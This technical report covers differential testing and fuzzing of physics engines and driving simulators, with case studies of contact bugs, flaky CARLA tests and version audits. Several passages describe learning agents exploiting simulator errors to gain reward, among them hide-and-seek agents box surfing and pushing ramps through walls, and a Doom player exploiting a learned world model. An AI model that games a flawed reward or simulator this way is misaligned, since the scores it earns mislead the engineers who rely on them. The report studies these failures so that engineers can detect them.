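# Differential testing of simulators: estimating bug rates and catching candidates that exploit them

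## Simulators, their errors, and the idea of comparing them

Differential testing finds errors in simulators, which are programs that predict physical events. A tester gives two or more simulators the same starting situation and the same actions, and treats a disagreement between their predictions as a sign that at least one of them is wrong. The method comes from compiler testing in the 1990s. It matters in robotics and automated driving because engineers there often choose plans, control policies and designs by how well they score in simulation, and errors in the simulator can make those scores wrong.

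In this report, a simulator is a program that predicts how a physical or traffic situation will unfold from a starting state and a sequence of actions. The broader term "world model" covers any model, hand-written or learned from data, used to predict the consequences of actions. A candidate is a plan, a policy (a rule that picks an action in each state), a design or a test scenario that gets a score in a simulator and that an engineer may select for that score.

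### How a physics simulator computes

A physics simulator keeps a state, a list of numbers that describes where everything is and how fast it is moving. For a robot arm, the list contains the angle and speed of each joint. The simulator repeatedly advances the state by a short time step, often a few milliseconds, until the run ends.

MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research, makes a convenient example, because MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter of its manual on the underlying mathematics, sets out the stages of a step in full. At the centre is one equation of motion:

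M·a + c = τ + Jᵀ·f

Here M is the inertia of the joints, a their acceleration, c the combined effect of gravity and rotation, and τ the force from motors, springs and the like. The forces f arise when bodies touch or a joint hits its limit, and Jᵀ converts them into forces at the joints. The state and the motor commands determine everything except f and a, and f is the harder of the two to compute.

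The simulator first works out which bodies are touching, a stage called collision detection. A scene with n shapes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 shapes make 499,500 pairs. Fast filters rule out most of them before any detailed geometry calculations. MuJoCo displays a mesh as designed but uses a simpler shape for collisions, the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without hollows that encloses the mesh. A mug therefore looks open on the screen but collides as a solid object, so a marble dropped into it comes to rest level with the rim unless the user has built the mug from several convex pieces.

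The contact solver then computes the forces at the contacts, and engines do this in different ways. The traditional formulation treats bodies as perfectly hard. With friction, this leads to a problem that is intractable in the worst case (NP-hard), so engines use approximations, which MuJoCo's developers complain are often poorly documented. MuJoCo lets bodies overlap slightly, which makes the problem easier to solve. Its developers regard the hard and soft formulations as two approximations to reality, each with its own weaknesses. Two engines without bugs can therefore give slightly different answers for the same block sliding across the same table.

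Once the forces are known, the acceleration follows, and the integrator turns it into a new velocity and position. The standard method, semi-implicit Euler, uses two lines:

new velocity = old velocity + time step × acceleration
new position = old position + time step × new velocity

The method treats the acceleration as constant during the step and applies the new velocity to the whole step. A dropped ball should fall 4.905 metres in one second. With a step of 10 milliseconds, the two lines give 4.954 metres, which is about 5 centimetres too far. With a step of 1 millisecond, the result is 5 millimetres too far.

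Other engines follow much the same plan. *Theory and Modeling*, the corresponding part of the manual for the newer engine Genesis World, divides a rigid-body simulation step into forward dynamics, collision detection and a constraint solve.

### What a driving simulator adds

A driving simulator adds other road users, sensors and detectors to this machinery. CARLA, which is common in automated driving research, moves its background traffic with a rule-based autopilot and a traffic manager, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026). SUMO, which simulates traffic across whole road networks, uses car-following formulas, which set each vehicle's speed based on the gap to the vehicle ahead.

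The simulated sensors give the driving software under test roughly the input it would receive on a road. CARLA's *Sensors and data* lists cameras, lidar (ranging by laser), radar and satellite positioning, among others. Few simulators do everything well. According to *Simulation to Reality* (2025), a survey of test facilities for automated vehicles, sensor simulators such as CARLA produce realistic images but often model other vehicles crudely, sometimes just moving them along preplanned paths. Vehicle-dynamics simulators such as CarMaker focus on the car's own motion and simplify behaviour.

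Detectors report events. CARLA has one for collisions between a vehicle and anything else in the scene, and another for crossed lane markings. The verdict, the pass-or-fail outcome of a run, commonly depends on these detectors, so a faulty one can reverse it even when every position and speed is right. NVD's *CVE-2024-33903 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, reports that CARLA's collision sensor, in versions up to 0.9.15.2, mishandles some situations involving pedestrians or bicycles. If the sensor misses the event, a run in which the car hits a cyclist is recorded as a pass.

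### Routine inaccuracy and rare large errors

The ball that falls 5 centimetres too far is an example of routine inaccuracy. This kind of error is small and appears on nearly every input. The user can reduce it by shortening the time step, which takes more computation. Engineers know about it and leave a margin for it.

Tunnelling occurs when a simulated object passes through another without a detected collision. Simulators normally check for collisions only at the end of each step, so a fast or thin object can be in front of a wall at one check and behind it at the next. Suppose a ball is 4 centimetres across, a wall is 5 centimetres thick and each step lasts 10 milliseconds. The ball and wall overlap for 9 centimetres of the ball's travel. At 5 metres per second, the ball moves 5 centimetres per step, so at least one check detects the overlap. At 30 metres per second, it moves 30 centimetres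 per step and passes through the wall in about seven throws out of ten. A test suite made up of slow throws would not reveal this error. MuJoCo has an optional setting that prevents it by sweeping shapes along their paths.

Errors of this kind are hard to see in an average. If a simulator misplaces an object by 10 metres on one input in 10,000, its average error rises by only one millimetre.

Nobody has counted all such failures, but some have been collected. In *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered 500 clips, mostly from video games, of physics failures such as a police car hovering over a street. Violations of gravity made up 40% of them and collision failures 13.2%. Those shares reflect what players noticed and posted online, so they can't be used to estimate how often an engine fails.

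Engineers mostly run simulators to find the best of many candidates. Errors that are rare and do little harm on random inputs are no longer rare among the top scores. This is because a simulator's score is the true value plus an error, and picking the highest score selects for both. Suppose an engineer scores 10,000 plans whose true values average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The best will be worth about 88. If each score is off by a point or so, the winner will still be one of the best plans. But if a plan worth 50 gets an error of +60, it scores 110 and comes first. An error of −60 does much less damage because it only moves a plan down the list. A candidate whose high score depends on a simulator error is an exploiting candidate, and the chance of ending up with one grows with the number of candidates tried.

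A learning algorithm does more than sample from a fixed pool. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, strengthens whatever raised the score last time, so once a policy has benefited from an error, training makes it exploit that error more. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) claims that the algorithm will inevitably find and exploit even the tiniest inaccuracies. No one has shown that this is inevitable, but the line between the two kinds of error can blur, since a small error that favours the policy at each of a thousand steps adds up to a large one.

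*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a robotic fish, argues more cautiously that a low-fidelity simulator is valid roughly over the motions used to fit its coefficients. Outside that range, a policy can gain reward from any behaviour the simulator cannot penalise. The experimenters note that their results do not prove this, because they never ran an unconstrained policy on the physical robot.

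Some evidence suggests that a simulator's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether policies trained in it will work elsewhere. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined a neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh trained 18 copies of the released network further, and all 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. But policies trained inside 13 of them failed when Singh ran them in a separate physics model. Policies can fail for reasons other than exploiting a simulator's errors, so 13 out of 18 is not a count of exploiting candidates. The separate model was also a simulator, which Singh had built by hand in MuJoCo, and the study did not use a real robot.

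### The agents that surfed on boxes

The best-known documented case comes from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents in a MuJoCo world of walls, ramps and movable boxes. Hiders earned +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers earned the reverse. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, but they received no reward for using tools.

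After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and by about 110 million, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before hiding. The researchers expected no further strategies. But at 380 million episodes, the seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing from the ramp onto the box, and riding the box across the floor to the fort, which Baker and colleagues called surfing. At 240 time steps an episode, 380 million episodes is about 91 billion steps of simulated play, far more than any human tester would watch.

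*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case among 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised the people who built them, and describes surfing as the exploitation of a bug in the physics simulator. According to the original explanation, though, an agent's movement action applied a force to its own body whether or not it was standing on the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it could push itself and the box along. MuJoCo correctly computed what the designers had specified, and the fault lay in the rule for movement. A second trick that Dharna and colleagues recount fits the word "bug" better, because it exploited the way the engine handles contact. Hiders found that they could force a ramp through the wall, out of the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner of the play area at just the right angle.

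The difference matters in practice to anyone who hopes to catch such behaviour with a second simulator. An engine with another contact solver might well have kept the ramp inside the wall. But it would still have let the seekers surf if the designers had carried over the same movement rule, because two simulators can share an error.

### Testing without a known right answer

A tester wants to find these errors before an optimiser does. Producing the inputs is the easier half of the job. Fuzzing tests software automatically with large numbers of generated or mutated inputs, and even its crudest form works on fragile software. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) cites an experiment in which random noise made a typical function of the C run-time library crash or hang in 30% of cases.

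Judging the outputs is harder. A test's oracle is the rule it uses to decide whether an output is wrong. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the problem as distinguishing correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Crashes are easy to detect, but a physics simulator that lets a ball pass through a wall still returns a well-formed table of positions. Software that watches the result is also unreliable at spotting errors. Li and colleagues mixed their 500 faulty clips with 500 fault-free ones and tested whether several automatic methods could tell them apart. The best method, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, classified 69.2% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. That model has long been superseded, so a newer one may do better.

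McKeeman got round the problem by comparing compilers with each other, so that nobody had to work out the right answer beforehand. At the computer maker Digital, he fed the same machine-generated C program to several compilers and compared what the compiled programs printed. If one printed something different from the others, he had a candidate for a bug. Computers can run millions of such tests, and people need to look only at the disagreements. The method is appealing for simulators too, because anyone can see that two engines have left a tumbling box in different places after forty contacts, even if no one can readily say where it should have come to rest.

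The compiler work also ran into difficulties that are worse for simulators. Random characters seldom got past a compiler's first stage, so McKeeman built generators at seven levels of quality, up to programs that resembled real ones. Two compilers could differ and both be right, because the C standard leaves some constructs open. McKeeman therefore regenerated each suspicious program with checks around its arithmetic and discarded it if it had broken the standard. He printed fewer digits to hide differences in rounding. A simulator tester can similarly set a tolerance and ignore smaller differences, but simulators have no counterpart to the C standard. The contact models of two engines differ by design, and they can only be judged against physical measurements, which are seldom available for the input in question.

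### What a proof in a model is worth

Simulator errors can undermine safety proofs. Suppose an engineer proves that a car following a certain plan never collides with anything, whatever other road users do within stated limits. The proof applies to a world model, and if that model doesn't register collisions with bicycles, the theorem can be true even though the car hits a cyclist in reality. Learned models carry the same risk. Dharna and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained a player for the video game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The player found a way of moving that kept the imitated monsters from ever firing in some runs, but such a policy fails in the actual game. Searching for a plan that passes a proof can still lead to plans that exploit model errors, because a plan that is safe only because of an error passes the same proof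 as one that is actually safe.

A second simulator offers a partial check, and how useful it is depends on three questions. The first is whether a disagreement between the two simulators comes from a bug in one of them or from legitimate differences in approximation. The second is what error rate a given rate of disagreement implies, since both simulators may make the same error. The third is whether the score of a candidate can be trusted when it was selected as the best of thousands.

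## What a discrepancy between two simulators shows

A discrepancy occurs when two simulators receive matched inputs and their outputs differ by more than a stated tolerance. It may come from a simulator bug, meaning that one program's output departs from what its own intended model implies. There are four other possible causes. The two programs may intentionally use different equations or approximations (a modelling difference), or they may solve the same equations with different integrators or step sizes (a numerical difference). In a chaotic system, a rounding error in the sixteenth digit can grow until the two runs no longer resemble each other. A simulator may also be flaky, meaning that repeated runs of the same input give different results.

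A tester can tell these causes apart by repeating the comparison with one thing changed.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Flakiness | Run the same input several times in one simulator | The runs differ from each other |
| Chaotic growth | Compare the outputs after a single step, then follow the gap | The gap starts at the size of a rounding error and grows exponentially |
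| Numerical difference | Shorten the time step in both simulators | The gap shrinks towards zero |
| Modelling difference | Shorten the time step, then read the documentation | The gap remains, and each simulator does what its documentation describes |
| Bug | Check each output against the documentation, or against a law the model must obey | The gap remains, and one output contradicts its own model |

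It makes sense to work down the table in order, because flakiness makes every later test harder to interpret. In a chaotic system, shortening the time step also changes the trajectory of a long run, even when nothing is wrong.

### A ball in two integrators

Suppose two simulators drop a ball from 1 metre onto a hard floor with a perfectly elastic bounce, so the ball should return to exactly 1 metre. When a step ends with the ball at or below the floor, both simulators put it back at floor level and reverse its velocity. Simulator A uses semi-implicit Euler, which moves the ball with its new velocity, while simulator B uses explicit Euler, which moves it with its old velocity.

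| Time step | Rebound height in A | Rebound height in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.971 m | 1.060 m | 89 mm |
| 1 ms | 1.000 m | 1.009 m | 8.9 mm |
| 0.1 ms | 1.000 m | 1.001 m | 0.9 mm |

The gap shrinks tenfold each time the time step is cut tenfold, so the cause is numerical. If B's floor instead returned only 90% of the ball's speed, B's rebound height would settle near 0.81 metres, however short the step. This would be a bug if B's manual specifies an elastic bounce, but a modelling difference if it describes a floor that absorbs energy. Each simulator's output is the same in either case, so comparing A with B cannot show which it is, and someone has to find out what B's developers intended.

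The tester also has to compare the right quantity. If a programmer had typed gravity into B as 9.18 instead of 9.81, the rebound heights would still agree with a fine time step, because an elastic ball returns to its starting height under any gravity. But the landing times would differ (0.467 seconds against 0.452), and the speeds would differ by 6% after the first step.

### Repeated runs that end differently

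Some variation between runs is deliberate. A driving simulator may draw random numbers to vary the behaviour of other road users, and a tester can remove that variation by fixing the seed of the random number generator. Unintended variation is harder to remove. CARLA runs on a game engine that splits its work across parallel threads, which don't always finish in the same order. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that the paths of vehicles and pedestrians in repeated CARLA runs deviated from their mean by up to 59 centimetres. The deviation stayed within 1 centimetre only when the computer was at most 75% busy and the run stopped at the first collision.

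In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the same driving network. They found that 31.3% of the scenarios were flaky, meaning that the number of safety violations changed between repeats. In one scenario, the car reached a four-way stop as another car approached. In some repeats it crossed safely, and in others it collided, ended up in a deadlock, or pushed its way out of a deadlock and hit two vehicles. The researchers assumed that the simulator caused the variation. Their later study, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, set out to examine that assumption. It used a newer CARLA release and 220 short routes, 43.6% of which were flaky. Collisions with other vehicles were among the most affected outcomes.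 MetaDrive, a simpler driving simulator, had no flaky scenarios in the earlier study and 3 in 1,000 in the later one.

Other measurements vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) gives a rate of 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failed test. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) studied two open-source simulators in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. Their results ranged from 4% to 74% of tests, depending on the set-up and the kind of flakiness counted, according to Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*.

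Rates like these can obscure real differences between simulators. Suppose a scenario fails at random in 10% of runs. If a tester runs it once in each of two identical copies of the same simulator, the verdicts differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Repeating the runs exposes random failures, but rare ones need many repeats. A scenario that fails in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of passing ten times in a row, so ten repeats probably undercount the flaky scenarios. Repeats are also slow. Valle and colleagues, who shorten failing tests to make them easier to debug, found that repeating every trial run enough times for a statistical comparison was prohibitively slow for long simulations.

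### The case against comparing physics engines

In *PHYFU*, Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023) considered using differential testing as the oracle for a physics engine fuzzer, but rejected it because a preliminary study convinced them that it would not work. They argue that even engines without bugs disagree, for two reasons.

One is that engines use different models of the same material. Soft objects resist being stretched, and there are several accepted formulas for how strongly. Xiao and colleagues mention the St. Venant-Kirchhoff model and corotated linear elasticity. For a rod of stiffness k stretched to λ times its natural length, the one-dimensional versions are:

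St. Venant-Kirchhoff: stress = k · λ(λ² − 1)/2
Corotated linear: stress = k · (λ − 1)

For a stretch of 1%, the results differ by only 1.5%. For a stretch of 50%, the first formula gives 0.94k and the second 0.50k, so the restoring force in one engine is almost twice that in the other, even though both engines correctly compute the formulas their designers chose.

The other reason is that engines solve their equations differently. Implicit Euler, which calculates forces from the state at the end of each step, drains energy from the simulated system, while symplectic (or semi-implicit) Euler nearly preserves it. For a weight on a frictionless spring, implicit Euler multiplies the energy by 1/(1 + h²ω²) at every step, where h is the time step and ω the angular frequency. If the weight bobs once a second and the step is 10 milliseconds, a third of the energy is gone after one second and 98%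 after ten. With symplectic Euler, a weight pulled down and released keeps its energy to within about 3% indefinitely.

CoppeliaSim is a robot simulator that lets the user switch between physics engines, and Coppelia Robotics' manual page *Physics engine differences* warns that they give "slightly or completely different results". The engines' settings rarely correspond one to one, so it is hard to give two engines the same input. With Bullet and ODE, for example, the user often has to adjust the masses of connected parts so that they aren't too different, while MuJoCo works with realistic masses.

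Careful tuning doesn't remove the differences between simulators. In *Predictable behavior during contact simulation*, Chung and Pollard (2016) rolled a one-metre cube down slopes of 0 to 30 degrees in four engines. They tuned each engine to match, as closely as possible, a formula for how many times the cube should tip over. The engines still gave very different results. On a 21-degree slope, the cube in ODE rolled twice when it should have rolled once. Chung and Pollard then pushed the cube across a flat floor in many directions and recorded which face ended up on top. Pushes below about 50 newtons produced regular patterns. Harder pushes sent the cube into the air, and small changes in the push could then alter the order of contacts and the final face.

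One of their results looks like something a differential test should catch. Bullet offers several contact solvers, and its documentation described one as an optimised version of another. With identical settings, the two produced very different amounts of wobble. Modelling choices are a poor explanation for this difference, because the documentation says that the two solvers use the same method.

### Narrower comparisons

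Xiao and colleagues make a good case against comparing whole trajectories across engines with different designs. A tester can still compare less than a whole trajectory, or choose simulators that should agree.

When two engines disagree about where colliding balls end up, checking conserved quantities can help show which is wrong, since neither should create energy. Xiao and colleagues found that an engine called Nimble did so because it applied impulses twice when several objects collided at the same moment. If a ball moving at 1 metre per second hits an equal ball at rest, the first should stop and the second should leave at 1 metre per second. With a doubled impulse, the first bounces back at 1 metre per second and the second leaves at 2, giving five times the original energy. Total momentum is unchanged, so a tester who checked only momentum would miss the bug. Energy checks also have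 limits, because friction and motors legitimately change the energy and implicit Euler loses some by design.

Another way to ignore harmless differences is to compare verdicts. Two engines may leave a box 2 centimetres apart and still agree that the robot delivered it. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) applies this idea to driving, on the expectation that tests are less flaky where two simulators agree. But verdicts can also differ for purely numerical reasons. *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov, 2015) describes a test in which a simulated robot hand held an object while the arm swung about. The largest time step at which the hand kept its grip was 16 milliseconds in MuJoCo, 2 in PhysX, a quarter of a millisecond in ODE and 1/32 of a millisecond in Bullet. At a step of 1 millisecond, two engines would have held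 the object and two would have dropped it. All four held it when the step was short enough, so the disagreement was numerical.

Erez and colleagues, who developed MuJoCo, also turned step refinement into a general measure of accuracy. They ran each engine with a time step of 1/64 of a millisecond to get a reference trajectory, then restarted it from points along that trajectory with longer steps and measured how far it strayed. They kept these runs short because, once two states have separated, further separation may be physically correct. The method compares each engine only with itself, so it needs no second engine or agreement about contact models, but it can't reveal a mistake in the engine's own model. For example, PhysX and Havok at the time ignored Coriolis forces, which affect rotating bodies, so their reference trajectories would have omitted them too.

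### An audit of 350 pairs of releases

The modelling objection mostly disappears when both simulators are versions of the same program. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) compared releases of Gym and Gymnasium, two libraries of standard training environments, and of the software that connects them to MuJoCo. The audit covered 350 pairs of versions across eleven environments. Each version ran in an isolated installation with identical starting states and actions. If the physics code had not changed, the outputs should match to the last bit, so the comparison needed no tolerance.

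Every bit matched in 275 pairs, all from small classic problems such as swinging up a pendulum. The other 75 pairs used MuJoCo, where the largest difference in the four non-chaotic environments was 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁵. Differences of this size typically appear when a compiler reorders additions, because computers round after each operation and the order affects the last digit.

The remaining environment was a double pendulum balanced on a cart. After the first step, thirteen pairs of releases differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is one unit in the last digit of a number near 1. The gap then grew tenfold every 32 steps, a rate at which a rounding difference reaches 0.045 in about 460 steps. By the end of the run, the pairs differed by between 0.045 and about 10, the point at which the environment caps the values it reports. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael concluded that the physics had not changed in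 any of the 350 pairs, although a tester looking only at the final differences would have concluded that it had.

Comparing versions of a library can only find errors that appear or disappear between releases. The audit found an older error by checking an invariant, an equation that must hold whatever the robot does. In Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, the reported fingertip position must match the position implied by the joint angles, but the two differed by about 6 × 10⁻⁹. The environment read the angles after the physics step but took the fingertip position from partway through it. Adding one line of code to refresh the position reduced the error to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. The error is far too small to affect training, but all six installations the researchers tried had it, so comparing them would not have revealed it.

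Finding no change is weak evidence unless the method can detect changes, so Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael planted fifteen faults in their own copies of two environments. The faults included a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0, a missing Coriolis term and two swapped sensor readings. Checking invariants detected all fifteen, identified the equation that each fault had broken, and raised no false alarms on two fault-free versions. Seven of the faults were wrong constants, and a further analysis identified the constant in all seven cases.

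Plain differential testing, which starts a faulty and a correct simulator from identical states and compares their outputs, also caught all fifteen faults. With noise added to the data, it still caught all fifteen, while the invariants caught twelve. The invariants were better at locating the fault. Matching the starting states also mattered, because statistical tests on runs with different starting states raised a false alarm on a fault-free version.

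Energy was a weak check at the settings people use. Gymnasium ships Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, with a time step of 0.2 seconds. At that step, the integrator's energy drift is large enough to hide a 30% error in a mass. With a step of 0.05 seconds, the method could locate errors of 0.1%. It found no usable invariants in Hopper and HalfCheetah, two simulated runners whose feet repeatedly strike the ground, so it offers little help in testing contact.

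### The can that flew out of the basket

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University found a bug in contact simulation that had been affecting published benchmarks. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, they describe a simulated robot that places a can in a basket and lets go. The can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single 4-millisecond physics step, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out and the benchmark records a failure. A video shows the can flying out but not the cause, which falls between two frames.

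Their tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step and flags objects that, on contact, start moving faster than the robot or gravity can explain. It can then replay the episode bit for bit with the same motor commands. To compare the simulator with what is in effect a slightly altered copy of itself, the researchers rerun the episode with one solver setting changed, usually from a tenth of a second before the sudden motion. Everything up to that point is identical, so any later difference comes from the change.

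The most important setting was the maximum speed at which PhysX, the physics engine, pushes overlapping objects apart. Limiting it to 1 metre per second turned 18 of 21 failures on the can task into successes. Making the can ten times heavier fixed 14, and giving the solver more iterations fixed 12. The speed limit changed no outcome in 133 episodes without such a jump.

This explained the violence of the ejection, but not why the can overlapped the basket in the first place. In fact it didn't. PhysX was reporting overlaps of about 2 centimetres between pieces that were typically 15 millimetres apart. Zhou and colleagues traced the false contacts to a fixed threshold in the collision code of PhysX 5.3.1. To measure the distance between two shapes, the code works with triangles, and it treats a triangle with sides ab and ac as having no area if

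|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³ (in metres)

The cross product is twice the triangle's area, so the rule discards triangles smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres. Thin basket walls produce many triangles that small. PhysX 5.4.0 uses 2⁻⁴⁶ instead, which lowers the limit to about 0.06 square millimetres. The researchers ran the collision code directly on the positions from 20 recorded false contacts. All 20 reappeared with the old threshold and none with the new one, while four genuine contacts kept their depth.

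A comparison between engines would have shown that something was wrong, but the discrepancy would have combined the effects of a bug and a modelling difference. Zhou and colleagues set the can at 300 positions in the basket with no robot present. PhysX threw it out in 91% of them and MuJoCo in 5%. When they made MuJoCo's contacts respond faster by cutting a time constant from 20 to 8 milliseconds, MuJoCo threw the can out in 42%. How quickly an engine separates overlapping objects is a design choice, but reporting an overlap between objects that don't touch is a bug. Changing only the threshold distinguishes the effect of the bug from that of the design choice.

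The researchers counted how many episodes contained an unexplained jump of this kind, which they call a contact artifact:

| Benchmark | Engine | Robot policy | Episodes | With an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | PhysX | LingBot-VA | 2,060 | 80 (3.9%) |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | PhysX | HyVLA | 220 | 10 (4.5%) |
| RoboDojo | PhysX | XR-1 | 40 | 7 (17.5%) |
| LIBERO | MuJoCo | π0.5 | 400 | 2 (0.5%) |
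| RoboCasa | MuJoCo | XR-1 | 300 | 5 (1.7%) |

On another benchmark, RoboLab, the tool flagged 20.7% of one policy's episodes and 11.2% of another's. People checked a sample of those flags and found that only 26% were real, so an automatic detector's flag rate can't be taken directly as a bug rate.

The overall percentages are low because the artifacts are concentrated in certain tasks. On five RoboTwin tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained an artifact. The bug also helped the policy at times, because a can ejected from the basket sometimes landed back in it. Of the 19 successes that contained an artifact, 10 became failures on replay. With the smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on these tasks, up from 89, and HyVLA rose from 90 to 94. The new gap is within sampling noise, but five policies ranked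 in the same order in the repaired engine as on a real robot, whereas HyVLA had ranked first in the original engine.

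## Fuzzing physics engines and driving simulators

Zhou and colleagues found the PhysX bug because a simulated can kept flying out of a basket. A fuzzer searches for such errors before they affect an experiment. Without a reference answer, its oracle has to check a relation that correct outputs always satisfy. This can be a physical law, agreement between two measurements of the same event, or agreement between two ways of running the same model.

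### Searching for the way back

After rejecting comparisons between engines, Xiao and colleagues built PhyFu, a fuzzer for differentiable physics engines. These engines run a simulation forward, then compute gradients in a backward phase. A gradient measures how much a result, such as the distance by which a throw missed, would change if the starting conditions changed slightly. Learning algorithms use gradients to improve the throw directly instead of by trial and error, so a wrong gradient can cause them to adjust it wrongly even when the engine predicts the motion correctly.

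One property lets PhyFu test both phases. If nothing in the motion destroys information about the start, then under fixed outside forces only one starting state leads to a given end state. A round of testing has four steps:

1. Take a starting state (the seed), choose random outside forces and simulate to the end.
2. Change the starting state slightly and simulate again with the same forces.
3. Compute the loss, which is the squared distance between the two end states, and use the engine's gradient to adjust the changed start so that the loss falls.
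4. Repeat the adjustment until the loss is below a threshold or the permitted number of attempts runs out.

The backward oracle requires the loss to converge to zero, because the search began close to the seed, where the loss is exactly zero, and correct gradients should lead there. The forward oracle applies when the two end states nearly coincide. If their starting states don't nearly coincide too, the forward simulation is wrong.

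Suppose a ball leaves at 3 metres per second in the seed run and 3.1 in the changed run, and the tester compares only the positions after one second, which are 10 centimetres apart. The gradient of the squared distance with respect to the changed run's speed is 0.2, so subtracting a quarter of the gradient lowers that speed from 3.1 to 3.05. Each adjustment halves the gap, which shrinks to a tenth of a millimetre after ten. Over the same ten adjustments, the gap would grow to 5.8 metres if the engine returned the gradient with the wrong sign, or stay at 10 centimetres if it returned zero.

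The two bouncing-ball simulators described earlier would fail the forward oracle, because they put any ball that has reached the floor back at floor level. If two balls are falling at 5 metres per second, one 1 centimetre above the floor and the other 4 centimetres above it, both reach the floor within a 10-millisecond step. After a correct bounce they would be 4 centimetres and 1 centimetre above the floor, but both simulators put them at floor level with the same upward speed. From then on the balls move identically, so their starting heights cannot be recovered from the end state.

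Xiao and colleagues assume that the motion is not chaotic, that the end state depends continuously on the start, and that there is no friction. Chaos would make the search fail even with correct gradients. Friction breaks the uniqueness property. If friction slows a block by 2 metres per second every second, a block launched from the zero mark at 2 metres per second stops at the 1-metre mark. A block launched from the 75-centimetre mark at 1 metre per second stops at the same place. Both simulations are correct, but the forward oracle would report an error.

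PhyFu defends the assumption by saying that users commonly turn friction off because engines support it poorly. That may be true of simulations of molecules or fluids, but robots need friction to grip and walk, and cars need it to steer. PhyFu's oracles therefore do not cover the situations in which most robot policies are scored.

PhyFu's two tests also miss wrong constants in frictionless scenes. An engine with the mistyped gravity from the earlier example passes both, because each end state still has exactly one start state and the gradients are correct for the wrong gravity. The tests detect motion that loses information and gradients that point the wrong way, so catching a wrong constant needs a check against a known equation, such as the invariants of Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael.

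### Valid starting states

If a fuzzer starts a simulation from an impossible situation, the result will also be impossible, but this doesn't indicate a bug in the engine. When Xiao and colleagues set the joints of a simulated robot arm at random, more than 70% of the resulting poses were plainly invalid, for example with the palm inside a hard surface. Brax, Google's engine, simulated an arm with its palm below the ground without giving a warning.

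PhyFu therefore starts from one state that a person has checked, pushes the objects around with random forces, and collects the resulting states as seeds. A correct engine reaches only valid states from a valid one, so if a seed is invalid, the engine has already made an error and a later report is not a false alarm. However, the seeds cover only states that random pushes can reach from the first state.

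Invalid starting states also turn up in published benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues checked the 2,000 stored starting states of LIBERO, a set of robot tasks that runs on MuJoCo, and found that 650 had objects inside the floor or the table, some nearly 4 centimetres deep. MuJoCo pushed these objects out at up to 1.83 metres per second. They came to rest before the robot acted, and one policy did about as well from the invalid states (96.2%) as from the others (94.8%). A fuzzer that used the invalid states as seeds would report many sudden movements that are not evidence of bugs in MuJoCo.

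PhyFu also chooses the order in which it tests its seeds. After each round, it measures how far each remaining seed is from the nearest seed that caused no error, and tests the most distant one next, on the assumption that the neighbours of a harmless seed are probably harmless too. For the same number of tests, this ordering found at least 13% more errors, typically 30% to 40% more, and in one case 195% more. The gains were largest for colliding balls in Brax and Nimble, where some errors appeared only when several objects collided at once. Computing the order took less than three hours of a 192-hour campaign.

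### Seven causes behind thousands of errors

Xiao and colleagues used PhyFu to test Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi, and Stanford's Nimble. Each engine simulated balls bouncing between walls and one scene of its own, such as a factory robot arm in Brax or a jumping elastic object in Taichi. PhyFu ran 10,000 inputs in each of the eight settings, and 5,932 of the 80,000 inputs (about 7%) triggered errors. The number per setting ranged from 427 for balls in Warp to 1,183 for balls in Brax. Taichi also crashed 23 times with invalid memory accesses, and the researchers had to use an older release of Nimble because of a crash in the latest one.

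The researchers found no clearly wrong position, velocity or gradient for 341 of the 5,932 inputs, and they count these as possible false positives. The total depends on the oracles' thresholds, which they set by hand, running 1,000 inputs at a time and adjusting the values after checking for false alarms.

With the developers' help, they traced seven bugs to a cause, two of which the developers had fixed by the time of publication. The paper describes one bug from each engine:

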